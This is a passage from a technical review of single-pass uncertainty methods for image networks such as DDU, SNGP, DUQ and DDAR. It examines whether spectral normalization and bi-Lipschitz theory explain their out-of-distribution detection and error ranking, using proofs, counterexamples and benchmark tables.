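| VGG-16, density | 0.893 | 0.866 | 0.868 | 0.757 | 0.743 |
| VGG-16 with SN, density | 0.896 | 0.864 | 0.866 | 0.760 | 0.741 |

DDU beat the ensemble in four of the five columns. It also beat SNGP, which scored 0.940 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.789 on CIFAR-100 against Tiny ImageNet in the same experiments. So a special output layer does not seem necessary. All the methods performed poorly on ImageNet. DDU reached only 0.594 against ImageNet-O with a ResNet-50, though softmax entropy was at chance.

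In the Wide ResNet, spectral normalization raised the AUROC of the density by 0.018 in the first column, 0.050 in the last, and at most 0.005 in the other three. In VGG-16 it made almost no difference to the density. This fits the theory, because the lower bound depends on residual connections, which VGG-16 lacks.

The table does not quite support the paper's conclusion that residual connections, which make the network sensitive to its input, matter more than the smoothness that spectral normalization adds. The Wide ResNet beats VGG-16 by a wide margin, but it also does so with plain softmax entropy, and it is the more accurate classifier. Comparing the density with entropy within the same network is a fairer test. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and no spectral normalization, using the density instead of entropy improves VGG-16's scores by 0.035 to 0.041 and the Wide ResNet's by 0.015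 to 0.022, so the density helps more in the network without residual connections. With CIFAR-100, it lowers both of VGG-16's scores, while it raises one of the Wide ResNet's by 0.101 and lowers the other by 0.034. Isolating the effect of residual connections would require removing them from an otherwise identical network.

DDU's network also has two small changes intended to preserve more of the input. When a standard ResNet reduces an image's resolution, its shortcut connection uses only one position in each two-by-two patch, while DDU's averages all four. DDU also uses a version of ReLU that multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. These changes could also contribute to a network's sensitivity. Gillis and Trappenberg repeat an earlier warning that the reliability of deterministic methods depends on such choices of architecture and training.

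Some later detectors apply the constraint to only part of the network. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Label Out-of-Distribution Detection with Spectral Normalized Joint Energy*, normalized the first 9 layers of a ResNet-101 for photographs that can contain several kinds of object. Their score sums log(1 + exp(logit)) over all labels. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, it wrongly accepted 54 percent fewer texture images than the best earlier method. A bi-Lipschitz guarantee for the whole network can't explain this improvement, because most of the layers were unconstrained and could still collapse distances.

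Spectral normalization might also help simply by regularizing the network, as weight decay does. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) compares the two in eight uncertainty methods, measuring how well nearby inputs keep their relative distances in feature space on a scale where 1 is perfect. Spectral normalization raised this value in all eight methods, by 0.21 on average, while weight decay barely changed it. So the effect of spectral normalization on distances goes beyond ordinary regularization, even where the theorem offers no guarantee.

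## Why image networks that reduce dimension cannot be bi-Lipschitz

The theorem about residual blocks requires the features to have as many dimensions as the input. Image networks don't meet this condition. A Wide ResNet, for example, turns the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image into 640 features. In *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) proved that a network that reduces dimension in this way cannot be bi-Lipschitz, whatever its weights. They then looked for another explanation of why detectors such as DUE do well.

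### A proof from topology

Suppose f maps n-dimensional space into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and suppose it is bi-Lipschitz. This leads to a contradiction:

1. The upper bound makes f continuous.
2. The lower bound makes f one-to-one, because inputs at distance d have features at least L₁·d apart.
3. Append n − m zeros to every feature vector. The extended function is still continuous and one-to-one, and it now maps n-dimensional space into itself.
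4. By a theorem that Brouwer published in 1911, the image of such a function contains a small ball around each of its points.
5. Every point of this image ends in a zero, so the image contains no ball.

Smith and colleagues don't present this as new mathematics, only as something that earlier work on these detectors had overlooked.

The proof assumes only that the network is continuous and one-to-one, so every continuous network with fewer features than inputs must give some pairs of different inputs the same features, even within a tiny region of the input space. Training can change which pairs these are but cannot eliminate them. The two inputs in a pair can also be far apart. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any sphere around any image, however large, contains two opposite points with identical features.

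### Walking along ignored directions

The topological proof doesn't show how to find such a pair, so Smith and colleagues add a constructive argument based on J, the Jacobian of the features. J has 640 rows and 3,072 columns, so there are at least 2,432 independent input directions in which the features don't change to first order. A step of length ε in one of these directions changes the features by an amount proportional to ε², so the ratio of feature distance to input distance is proportional to ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, one step is enough to rule out a positive lower bound for a differentiable network.

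We can find distant pairs by taking many small steps, each in a direction that the Jacobian at the current point maps to zero. If a step of length ε changes the features by at most ε², then 1,000 steps of length 0.01 make a path of length 10 and change the features by at most 0.1. With 10,000 steps of length 0.001, the path is just as long and the change is at most 0.01.

However, a long path doesn't always lead far away. Smith and colleagues require that no two steps point in opposing directions, but 1,000 steps of length 0.01 at right angles to one another satisfy this and end only 0.32 from the start. A walk along ignored directions can also go round in a circle. For example, if a network maps each point in the plane to its squared distance from the origin, a walk from (1, 0) along the ignored directions follows the unit circle and never gets more than 2 units from its start. Thousands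 of ignored directions give the walk more room to move away, but how far it gets depends on the network. Smith and colleagues describe this argument as less precise than the topological one.

### How much distance has to go

One could object that a few coinciding pairs don't matter in practice. A counting argument shows that the loss is large at ordinary distances too. Take a ball of inputs with radius R and fill it with points at least R/10 apart. There is room for at least 10ⁿ of them. Their features must be at least L₁R/10 apart and must all lie within L₂R of the features of the centre, which leaves room for at most (1 + 20·L₂/L₁)ᵐ points. Therefore

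1 + 20·L₂/L₁ ≥ 10^(n/m).

With 3,072 inputs and 640 features, the right-hand side is about 63,000, so L₂/L₁ is at least 3,000. For points R/100 apart, the ratio is at least 20 million. If the inputs we care about fill the ball in every direction, any network with these dimensions must stretch some distances thousands of times as much as others.

### Two departures from the theorem

The published detectors do not meet the conditions of the residual-block theorem, partly because they reduce the dimension. Van Amersfoort and colleagues knew this was risky, so they put DUE's Gaussian process directly on the last convolutional layer. Reducing the features further, to 25 dimensions, would have made collapse more likely.

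Second, their normalization coefficients are too large to give a useful lower bound. A residual block whose correction g has Lipschitz constant L has a lower constant of 1 − L, which is −2 for DUE's coefficient of 3 and −5 for SNGP's 6. Distances are never negative, so any function satisfies these bounds. Liu and colleagues suspect that convolutions need large coefficients because spectral normalization controls their true norm imprecisely, and because batch normalization and dropout can rescale a layer.

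The DNA sequence experiment used a coefficient of 10 in a network with one convolution, a pooling layer and a dense layer. This network has no residual connections, so the residual-block theorem would not apply to it at any coefficient. Normalization still helped on this task, but the theorem can't explain why.

An appendix to Smith and colleagues' paper gives a different lower constant for a contractive block, 1/(1 + L), which is too large. For example, if g(x) = −0.5x, then L = 0.5 and x + g(x) halves every distance, but a lower constant of 1/(1 + L) would mean that no distance shrinks to less than two thirds of its original value. Their later proof uses the correct value, 1 − L.

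This analysis proves that the image networks in question cannot be bi-Lipschitz, and instead makes a weaker claim about one part of the image. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* nevertheless cites it as support for the view that spectral normalization leads to bi-Lipschitz networks.

### What downsampling removes

Image networks reduce resolution mostly with strided convolutions, which move the filter several pixels at a time. A convolution with a stride of 2 is equivalent to an ordinary convolution followed by decimation, which keeps every second pixel in each direction and discards the rest. Pooling layers can be split in the same way. A residual network then consists of blocks that keep the resolution, which normalization can constrain, and decimation steps, which have no learned parameters.

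Smith and colleagues describe what decimation discards using the Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image and represent its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves represent fine texture and sharp edges. If a row of pixels can represent frequencies up to u_max, decimating it by a factor D lowers that limit to u_max/D.

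Decimation turns high frequencies into false low ones, an effect called aliasing. For example, keeping every second pixel of a row with the values 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on gives 1, 1, 1, the same result as for a uniform row of ones. Many networks therefore blur the image before decimating it. The striped row then becomes approximately zero everywhere, so it can be told apart from the uniform row, but the stripes are still lost. Blurring makes the loss more predictable but not smaller, because decimation by 2 in both directions keeps only a quarter of the values with or without it.

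Low frequencies can pass through decimation intact. The remaining question is whether the residual blocks keep low-frequency differences alive until they get there.

### The low-frequency theorem

Let H be a filter that removes every frequency above the cutoff. For a network with two layers of stride 2, the cutoff is u_max/4. Smith and colleagues' theorem states that

(1 − L)·‖H(x) − H(y)‖ ≤ ‖H(f(x)) − H(f(y))‖

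for a residual block f(x) = x + g(x), where g has a Lipschitz constant L below 1. It has one further condition: the difference x − y must have more of its spectrum in the low-frequency band than in any other band of the same width, wherever it enters a ReLU.

The inequality follows from the triangle inequality if g shrinks low-frequency distances by a factor of L, so the proof has to check how each part of g affects these distances. Convolutions multiply each frequency by its own factor, and normalization keeps these factors below 1. Batch normalization multiplies a whole channel by one number. The ReLU is harder to analyze because it can move energy between frequencies. It multiplies the image by a mask of zeros and ones, which blends the spectrum of the image with that of the mask. Smith and colleagues argue that this blending can only take energy out of a dominant band, and that the ReLU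 therefore cannot increase the low-frequency distance.

This step is not correct in general. Take a row of four pixels x = (1, 1, 1, −0.5), let y be all zeros, and set the cutoff so low that H keeps only the average. The zero-frequency component of the difference has magnitude 2.5 and the other three have magnitude 1.5 each, so the condition holds. The ReLU replaces −0.5 with 0, which increases the difference between the averages from 0.625 to 0.75. Now let g(x) be −5/6 times ReLU(x), so that L = 5/6. The block maps x to (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, −1/2), whose average is 0, and it maps y to zeros. This removes all of the low-frequency distance, although the theorem guarantees that at least a sixth of it remains. The proof uses only the magnitudes of the frequency components and does not account for cancellation between them.

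The theorem therefore needs a stronger condition. Smith and colleagues mention two other limits. The theorem does not cover pairs of inputs that differ mainly in high frequencies, and a low-frequency difference between two inputs may not stay low-frequency in the later layers.

The last step of the Wide ResNet is also a problem. It produces 640 features by averaging each of the 640 channels in the final feature map over its 8 by 8 positions, and an average keeps only the zero frequency. If we also apply the decimation argument to this step, the theorem guarantees only that the network preserves differences in the average colour of two images.

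### Checks on trained networks

Because the proof has these gaps, the argument depends more on the experiments. Smith and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with spectral normalization coefficients from 0.9 to 9 and without spectral normalization. To match their analysis, they moved batch normalization out of the residual branches and used blurring wherever the network reduces resolution. They then counted the image pairs for which g reduced the low-frequency distance, as the theorem requires. The first three result columns give the share of such pairs, and the last two give AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

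| Coefficient | MNIST, first block | FashionMNIST, worst block | CIFAR-10, every block | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94.5% | 0.935 | 0.869 |
| 0.95 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94.6% | 0.917 | 0.868 |
| 0.99 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94.9% | 0.933 | 0.873 |
| 3 | 69% | 98% | 100% | 95.8% | 0.941 | 0.897 |
| 6 | 55% | 92% | 100% | 95.5% | 0.930 | 0.892 |
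| 9 | 61% | 85% | 100% | 95.6% | 0.923 | 0.897 |
| None | 60% | 86% | 100% | 95.5% | 0.956 | 0.902 |

Violations were rare outside the first MNIST block. With coefficients above 1, the networks failed the check more often early in training and mostly passed it by the end. Smith and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for this.

The perfect results for Lipschitz constants below 1 may be less informative than they look. The paper describes the check in two ways, with the filter either after g, as in the theorem, or before it. If the filter comes before g, every pair passes automatically, because a function with a Lipschitz constant below 1 shrinks all distances. A pass also doesn't show how much of the distance between two points is preserved. If g reduces that distance by only 1 percent, the guaranteed lower constant for the pair is 0.01.

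The condition that low frequencies dominate held less often than the conclusion. It held for 80 percent of MNIST images, 86 percent of FashionMNIST images and 66 percent of CIFAR-10 images. After the first block, it held for only about a fifth of the FashionMNIST feature maps. Something other than this condition must therefore keep the low-frequency distances from collapsing.

Spectral normalization doesn't seem to be what makes networks pass the check. On CIFAR-10, networks without it passed every time, just like the constrained ones, so passing can't explain an advantage of normalized networks over ordinary ones. There was no such advantage in this experiment, where the unconstrained networks had the highest AUROC on both OOD datasets. Their lead over networks with a coefficient of 3 is within the error on SVHN, but on CIFAR-100 the coefficients that satisfy the theory lowered AUROC by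 about three points. With FashionMNIST as the in-distribution data and MNIST as OOD, all the AUROCs were between 0.979 and 0.988, too close together to show that any setting is better.

The strictest coefficients also lowered accuracy, so the features may have been worse. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) found a similar pattern with adversarial training, which makes a network smoother by training it on images altered to fool it. Of four Wide ResNets with the same architecture, the three with adversarial training were generally worse at OOD detection, and detection got worse as accuracy fell. The paper attributes this to feature quality, but adversarial training also changes smoothness, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

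### Searching for collapsed pairs

Natural images may never expose a collapse that a deliberate search would find. The walk described earlier is too slow for this, since it needs the full Jacobian at every step, so Smith and colleagues use a cheaper version:

1. Start from an image x₀, compute its features f(x₀) and alter the image slightly.
2. Compute the gradient of the distance between the current features and f(x₀).
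3. Pick a random direction and remove the part of it that lies along this gradient.
4. Take a small step in the remaining direction, and go back to step 2.

Each step leaves the feature distance unchanged to a first approximation, though small errors accumulate. Restricting the random directions to high or low frequencies produces pairs that differ mainly in that frequency band.

On CIFAR-10, the search moved images by about 4.47 units. The features moved by 0.89 with a normalization coefficient of 0.9, by 0.75 with a coefficient of 3, and by 0.67 without normalization. This favours strict normalization, but these are raw distances, and a network with larger features overall would also show more movement.

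In theory, low-frequency changes should affect the features more than high-frequency changes do, but without normalization they moved the features less (0.48 compared with 0.69). The order was the same at every coefficient. Smith and colleagues conclude that the search finds inputs whose differences are no longer mostly low-frequency in the later layers.

To test this, they put a low-pass filter after every residual block, which enforces the condition. The search could no longer find low-frequency changes that left the features nearly unchanged. It inevitably still found high-frequency ones, because the filters remove that information. These results confirm the explanation, but the filters are not a practical solution because they reduced accuracy considerably.

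### Preserving distance only where the data lie

Liu and colleagues argue that a network doesn't have to preserve every distance. Most arrangements of pixels look like noise, and natural images occupy a small part of pixel space. On this view, they lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. If only distances on the manifold matter, the inputs don't fill a ball in pixel space, so neither the topological proof nor the counting argument necessarily applies.

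Such a reduction is mathematically possible. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random linear projection onto enough dimensions will, with high probability, preserve all distances within a finite set of points up to a small relative error. A later version covers whole manifolds. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that the number of dimensions needed for this version grows in proportion to the dimension of the manifold but only logarithmically with the dimension of the surrounding space.

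OOD inputs, however, need not lie on the manifold. Suppose that the training data lie along the first axis of a 3,072-dimensional space and that the network keeps only the first coordinate. The network preserves every distance between training points, so both Lipschitz constants are 1 on the manifold. But an input 10 units off the axis can get the same features as a training point, so being bi-Lipschitz on the manifold does not prevent feature collapse outside it.

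A detector needs the distance from any input at all to the training data. Iwen and Roach (2022), in *On Outer Bi-Lipschitz Extensions of Linear Johnson-Lindenstrauss Embeddings of Low-Dimensional Submanifolds*, prove that a map to fewer dimensions can preserve this. For a smooth, bounded manifold and any error ε between 0 and 1, there is a function f with

(1 − ε)·‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ (1 + ε)·‖x − y‖

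for every x on the manifold and every y in the whole space. The number of dimensions depends on the manifold's shape and grows with 1/ε². No linear map to fewer dimensions can do this.

In the example, the features need only two numbers, the first coordinate and the distance from the axis. These give the exact distance from any input to any training point. Two inputs off the axis can still have the same features, as the dimension theorem requires, but they are then equally far from every training point, so a detector that uses these distances loses no information it needs.

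Reducing the dimension therefore doesn't by itself prevent OOD detection, but nothing in the detectors' training encourages the network to learn a feature like the distance from the axis. That distance is zero for every training example, so it doesn't help to predict the labels, and spectral normalization limits how far a layer can stretch distances without adding any features. The lemma about random projections doesn't solve this problem. A random projection would probably keep a given OOD input away from the data because it is chosen without regard to either, whereas a trained classifier discards directions because they don't affect the labels.

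We could also define the manifold more broadly, to include all natural photographs. House numbers and CIFAR-100 images would then lie on it, but the network would still have been trained on only ten classes, and random noise or the output of a faulty camera would remain outside. Noise is easy to detect in practice. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with CIFAR-10 and softmax confidence, the AUROC for random noise was 0.981 for the ordinary network, 0.997 with the Gaussian process alone and 0.999 for SNGP. These networks therefore do respond to inputs far from any photograph, but spectral normalization contributes little to that response.

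When a block changes the dimension, its shortcut can't pass on the input unchanged and needs a distance-preserving reduction. *Distance Preserving Machine Learning for Uncertainty Aware Accelerator Capacitance Predictions* (2023) compares a spectrally normalized dense layer with a singular value decomposition for this step. The decomposition can keep the directions in which the training data vary most. Using it is a linear form of the manifold argument and has the same weakness, because a deviation in any discarded direction is lost.

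Even on the manifold, training tends not to preserve distances. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects feature collapse with neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples of a class shrink towards a single point. A network in that state no longer preserves distances within each class, even for its training data. The paper uses measures of neural collapse to assess whether a network's features suit uncertainty estimation, and proposes a method that needs neither retraining nor spectral normalization.

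## Calibration when images degrade gradually

Most of the experiments so far measured how well a detector separates two datasets, such as photographs of animals and pictures of house numbers. But images from a car's camera drift gradually away from the training data as dusk falls or rain sets in, while the classes stay the same. The network makes more mistakes as the images degrade, and its uncertainty is useful only if it is high on those mistakes. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues tested whether deterministic methods achieve this.

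They point out that a separate model of the images could do OOD detection without the classifier. Predicting errors has to involve the classifier, because one network may correctly classify a blurred image that another misclassifies.

### Corruptions, dusk and rain

For the first test, the researchers trained models on clean CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 images and evaluated them on corrupted ones. They used 15 kinds of corruption, including noise and motion blur, each at five levels of severity. Every method used a ResNet-50, and the results are averages over five training runs.

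The other two tests used semantic segmentation, where the network labels every pixel. One applied the same corruptions to Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. The other used the driving simulator CARLA. The researchers trained on midday scenes from four simulated towns, with 32 sequences of 500 frames from each. They then lowered the sun from directly overhead to 5 degrees below the horizon, taking smaller steps near the end, where the scene changes fastest. They also increased the rain in four steps.

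### Ranking errors instead of checking probabilities

ECE compares predicted probabilities with accuracy, but most of these methods don't output their uncertainty as a probability. DUQ produces a distance to a centroid, and DDU produces a feature density. Postels and colleagues therefore used "calibration" more loosely, to mean how well the uncertainty ranks wrong predictions above right ones. Their AUROC is the probability that a random wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a random right one, so it depends only on the order of the scores, as in OOD detection.

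Their second measure is the relative area under the lift curve (rAULC):

1. Sort the predictions from least to most uncertain.
2. For every fraction q of the list, starting from the top, compute the accuracy within it and divide by the overall accuracy.
3. Average these ratios and subtract 1.
4. Divide by the value for a perfect ranking, which puts all the right predictions first.

A perfect ranking has an rAULC of 1, and a random one has an rAULC of 0 on average. For example, if four predictions are ranked in the order right, wrong, right, wrong, the accuracies over the first one, two, three and four predictions are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. Dividing these by the overall accuracy of 1/2 gives 2, 1, 4/3 and 1, and their average minus 1 is 0.33. A perfect ranking would give 0.58, so the rAULC is 0.33/0.58, or 0.57. The AUROC for the same ranking is 0.75.

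The lift curve gives more weight to errors made with high confidence. When predictions are sorted from most to least confident, the orders "right, wrong, wrong, right" and "wrong, right, right, wrong" both have an AUROC of 0.5, but the first has an rAULC of 0.29 and the second has an rAULC of −0.29.

For each corruption, the researchers computed both measures over the clean images and all severities together. A method therefore gets credit for being more uncertain about damaged images in general, as well as for ranking predictions on equally damaged images.

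### Results on corrupted CIFAR images

| Method | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | AUROC | rAULC | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | AUROC | rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 88.2% | 0.782 | 0.708 | 61.0% | 0.762 | 0.596 |
| Dropout | 88.5% | 0.866 | 0.829 | 61.5% | 0.818 | 0.726 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.0% | 0.850 | 0.833 | 62.8% | 0.824 | 0.713 |
| SNGP | 90.3% | 0.833 | 0.766 | 61.1% | 0.788 | 0.623 |
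| DUQ | 86.0% | 0.773 | 0.614 | – | – | – |
| DDU | 88.4% | 0.673 | 0.441 | 60.9% | 0.635 | 0.339 |
| MIR | 88.9% | 0.790 | 0.697 | 61.7% | 0.726 | 0.514 |
| DCU | 94.5% | 0.794 | 0.706 | 64.2% | 0.750 | 0.558 |

Dropout and the ensemble ranked errors best. SNGP came next and was the only deterministic method in the table that beat softmax entropy on all four measures. It is also much faster than dropout, which has to repeat each prediction. With ten repetitions, dropout took 5.17 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.44 for SNGP and 0.36 for an ordinary softmax network.

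SNGP's advantage over softmax doesn't show that the Lipschitz constraint helps, because the study didn't test SNGP without spectral normalization. Liu and colleagues made that comparison in their 2022 experiments and found practically the same ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images with and without spectral normalization.

The comparison of DDU with MIR and DCU is more informative. All three fit Gaussians to the features and use the density as their score, but only DDU uses spectral normalization. MIR trains an extra decoder to reconstruct the image from its features, so that the features keep more information. DCU first trains the network to recognize altered copies of the same image. On CIFAR-10, MIR and DCU both had an AUROC of about 0.79, compared with 0.673 for DDU. DCU's long pretraining also made it a better classifier, but MIR was about as accurate as DDU. Without a density score on unconstrained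 features, we can't tell whether spectral normalization hurt DDU's performance or just didn't improve it.

### Results on street scenes

The mean intersection over union (mIoU) measures segmentation quality here. For each class, it divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the area covered by at least one of them, then averages the ratios over the classes.

| Method | Cityscapes: clean mIoU | AUROC | rAULC | Simulator: clean mIoU | AUROC | rAULC |
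|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.503 | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.422 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| Dropout | 0.506 | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.410 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.525 | 0.835 | 0.751 | 0.428 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.519 | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.424 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| DDU | 0.505 | 0.731 | 0.542 | 0.408 | 0.467 | −0.038 |
| MIR | 0.504 | 0.729 | 0.564 | 0.412 | 0.744 | 0.619 |

In the simulator, DDU was slightly worse than chance at detecting wrongly labelled pixels, which tended to have lower uncertainty than correctly labelled ones. The feature map is coarser than the image, so the researchers had to interpolate the densities to get a value for each pixel. Interpolation can't fully explain the result, because they also used it for MIR, which had an AUROC of 0.744.

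The paper concludes that ensembles were best calibrated in the simulator and that SNGP consistently beat softmax entropy, but its numbers don't quite support this. SNGP scored marginally below softmax entropy on both measures, and the ensemble scored above softmax entropy on only one. Dropout scored below softmax entropy on both, and its low rAULC suggests that it made some very confident errors. So in the test closest to real driving, the ordinary softmax network did about as well as any method.

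### Does a stricter constraint help?

If distance preservation makes the uncertainty informative, a stricter constraint should make it more informative. Postels and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST digits with various regularization strengths and tested them on digits rotated by 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 20. Regularization strength correlated positively with the rAULC for MIR (0.76) and SNGP (0.58), but negatively for DDU (−0.30) and DUQ (−0.83). Rank correlations, which don't assume a linear relationship, had the same signs, and MIR's was higher at 0.96.

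The signs for DDU and SNGP are ambiguous. The researchers describe the figures as correlations with regularization strength, but in these two methods a smaller value of the setting they varied means a stricter constraint. If they correlated the rAULC with the setting itself, the signs have to be reversed, and a stricter constraint went with better rankings in DDU and worse ones in SNGP. If they correlated it with strictness, these effects are swapped. Either way, the constraint had opposite effects in the two methods, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that stricter is better. The researchers also found no clear effect of Lipschitz regularization on FashionMNIST or on OOD detection.

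The experiment is a poor test of bi-Lipschitz constraints, however. Its networks have three hidden layers of 100 units, so the first layer reduces 784 pixels to 100 numbers. No setting can give such a network a positive lower bound, and spectral normalization could only limit how far distances stretched. Rotation is also an awkward way to degrade digits, because a 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9. If a network confidently calls it a 9, that counts as an error, but no measure of unfamiliarity should be expected to catch it.

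### Why density ranks errors badly

The paper's main explanation is that feature density does not depend on the prediction. Familiar inputs can be ambiguous, like many of the digits in Dirty-MNIST, and these have a high density even though the model has a good chance of mislabeling them. An oddly drawn but unmistakable 7 has a low density, yet the model probably labels it correctly. SNGP avoids this problem because it computes uncertainty from the predicted class probabilities.

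A second explanation is the familiar objection that spectral normalization works with Euclidean distance, which is a poor measure of similarity between images. For example, if a row of pixels alternates between 1 and −1, shifting the stripes by one pixel changes every value by 2, while erasing them by setting every pixel to 0 changes every value by only 1.

The appendix adds that deterministic methods ignore uncertainty about the network's weights. If θ stands for the weights and q(θ) for their distribution given the training data, the distribution of the features z should be

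p(z | data) = ∫ [ ∫ p(z | x, θ) p(x | data) dx ] q(θ) dθ.

A deterministic method uses a single θ and so drops the outer integral. This fits the good results of dropout and ensembles, which vary the weights. But dropping the integral can't be the main reason DDU did poorly, because softmax entropy also comes from a single set of weights and ranked errors much better than DDU.

### Was this a fair test of DDU?

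DDU is designed to rank errors by softmax entropy rather than density, so Postels and colleagues arguably tested the wrong score.

The 2026 benchmark of the software library *probly* supports this defence. It uses softmax entropy to reject DDU's least certain predictions and measures accuracy on the rest, averaged over all rejection rates. DDU scored 0.995 on CIFAR-10 and 0.928 on ImageNet, slightly above an ordinary network's 0.993 and 0.927. The test images were undamaged, so the result doesn't show how well softmax entropy would work on images taken at dusk.

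The defence is incomplete because a good detector of damage would have done fairly well in the original test. Suppose half the images are clean and classified with 90 percent accuracy, and half are damaged and classified with 50 percent accuracy. A score of 1 for every damaged image and 0 for every clean one would have an AUROC of 0.74 for errors, even though it can't rank the images within either half. The actual mixture of severities was different, so 0.74 is not a benchmark for DDU's 0.673, but a density that responded strongly to damage should have gained some AUROC from doing so.

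DDU's density was also poor at OOD detection in this study. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.663 against SVHN and 0.638 against CIFAR-100, compared with 0.979 and 0.913 in DDU's own paper. The networks may partly explain the lower scores, since they were only 88 percent accurate, while the Wide ResNets in the SNGP and DUE experiments reached about 96 percent. The researchers also chose each method's regularization by validation loss. This procedure had removed DUQ's gradient penalty entirely, and there is no reason to expect it to favour a strict constraint in DDU.

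*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* used degraded images to test the density on the task it is meant for. The researchers mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with corrupted ones and measured whether each method's uncertainty was higher on the corrupted ones. The corruption was at the second of five levels, enough to reduce accuracy by 27 percent. Of the 18 methods tested, DDU was the worst, with an AUROC of 0.675. The best was the Mahalanobis method, which also fits Gaussians to the features but uses no spectral normalization. It had an unfair advantage because its training included corruptions of this severity, and it lost its lead at the next level. Still, two very different studies found DDU's density insensitive to gradual damage.

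The same benchmark lends some support to DDU's idea of using two scores, even though DDU's own density did badly on it. It shows that separate scores can measure different things. The Mahalanobis score was unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image, which is a measure of ambiguity, and its rank correlation with the ordinary network's uncertainty was only 0.15. By contrast, the standard formula for splitting one uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts gave parts that had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 with each other for every method on ImageNet.

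### A method without the constraint

Some researchers have since concluded that the Lipschitz constraint is an obstacle. Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, base their case on a theorem about Gaussian inputs. If the inputs have standard deviation σ in every direction and a function f with one output has Lipschitz constant τ, the probability that f(x) differs from its mean by more than s is at most

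2·exp(−s²/(2τ²σ²)).

With σ = 1 and s = 3, the bound is 0.02 for τ = 1 and about 3 in 100 million for τ = 0.5. Zhang and colleagues infer that small Lipschitz constants make feature collapse worse. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* makes a similar argument. The same objection applies to both, because uniform shrinkage does no harm if the length scale shrinks along with the features.

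Their alternative, DDAR, builds on DUQ but has neither a gradient penalty nor spectral normalization:

1. Compute the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and each of m trainable reference vectors, called prototypes.
2. Replace each cosine by exp(−cosine).
3. Use the resulting m numbers as the features for DUQ's centroids.

Two extra terms in the loss are meant to keep the prototypes apart and to make each input depend on several of them. (As printed, the first term would pull the prototypes together, presumably because of a sign error.)

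Zhang and colleagues' proposition states only an upper bound, although they describe the new features as distance preserving. A lower bound is impossible because the cosine ignores a vector's length, so the feature vectors (1, 0) and (100, 0) get identical values. DDAR discards length, which could matter for OOD detection because Pearce and colleagues found that strange images tend to produce short feature vectors. The upper bound also fails near the origin. Two very short vectors that point in opposite directions are close together, but their cosines with a prototype along the same line are 1 and −1.

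Despite these gaps in the theory, Zhang and colleagues report that DDAR outperformed earlier single-pass methods and was competitive with ensembles on image and text data. If so, a network can detect OOD inputs well without an explicit Lipschitz constraint. But the prototypes and extra losses also changed, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of removing the constraint.

### Standing in 2026

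The benchmark in *probly* compares these methods with ensembles and other detectors under the same conditions. It uses a ResNet-18 trained from scratch for CIFAR-10 and a pretrained ResNet-50 for ImageNet, with three runs of each. "Rejection" is the average accuracy after discarding uncertain predictions, as above. The OOD columns give AUROCs. Near OOD images resemble the training classes, while far OOD images include textures and, for CIFAR-10, digits and scenes.

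| Method | CIFAR-10: rejection | Near OOD | Far OOD | ImageNet: rejection | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.994 | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| DUQ | 0.992 | 0.857 | 0.902 | – | – | – |
| SNGP | 0.991 | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| DDU | 0.995 | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
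| Ensemble of 10 | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

On CIFAR-10, DDU used a single pass and matched an ensemble of ten networks at OOD detection. On ImageNet, its density was much worse than an ordinary network at detecting near OOD images. One reason may be that ImageNet, like CIFAR-100, has too few training images per class, with only about 1,300 compared with a ResNet-50's 2,048 features.

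SNGP did worse than the ordinary network in every column, which contradicts the results of Liu and colleagues. The benchmark used the settings from the original papers, including the limit of 6 on the spectral norm, whereas Liu and colleagues recommend tuning that limit for each new dataset. For ImageNet, the benchmark's researchers also added the constraint to a network that had already been trained without it, then trained it for only 20 more epochs.

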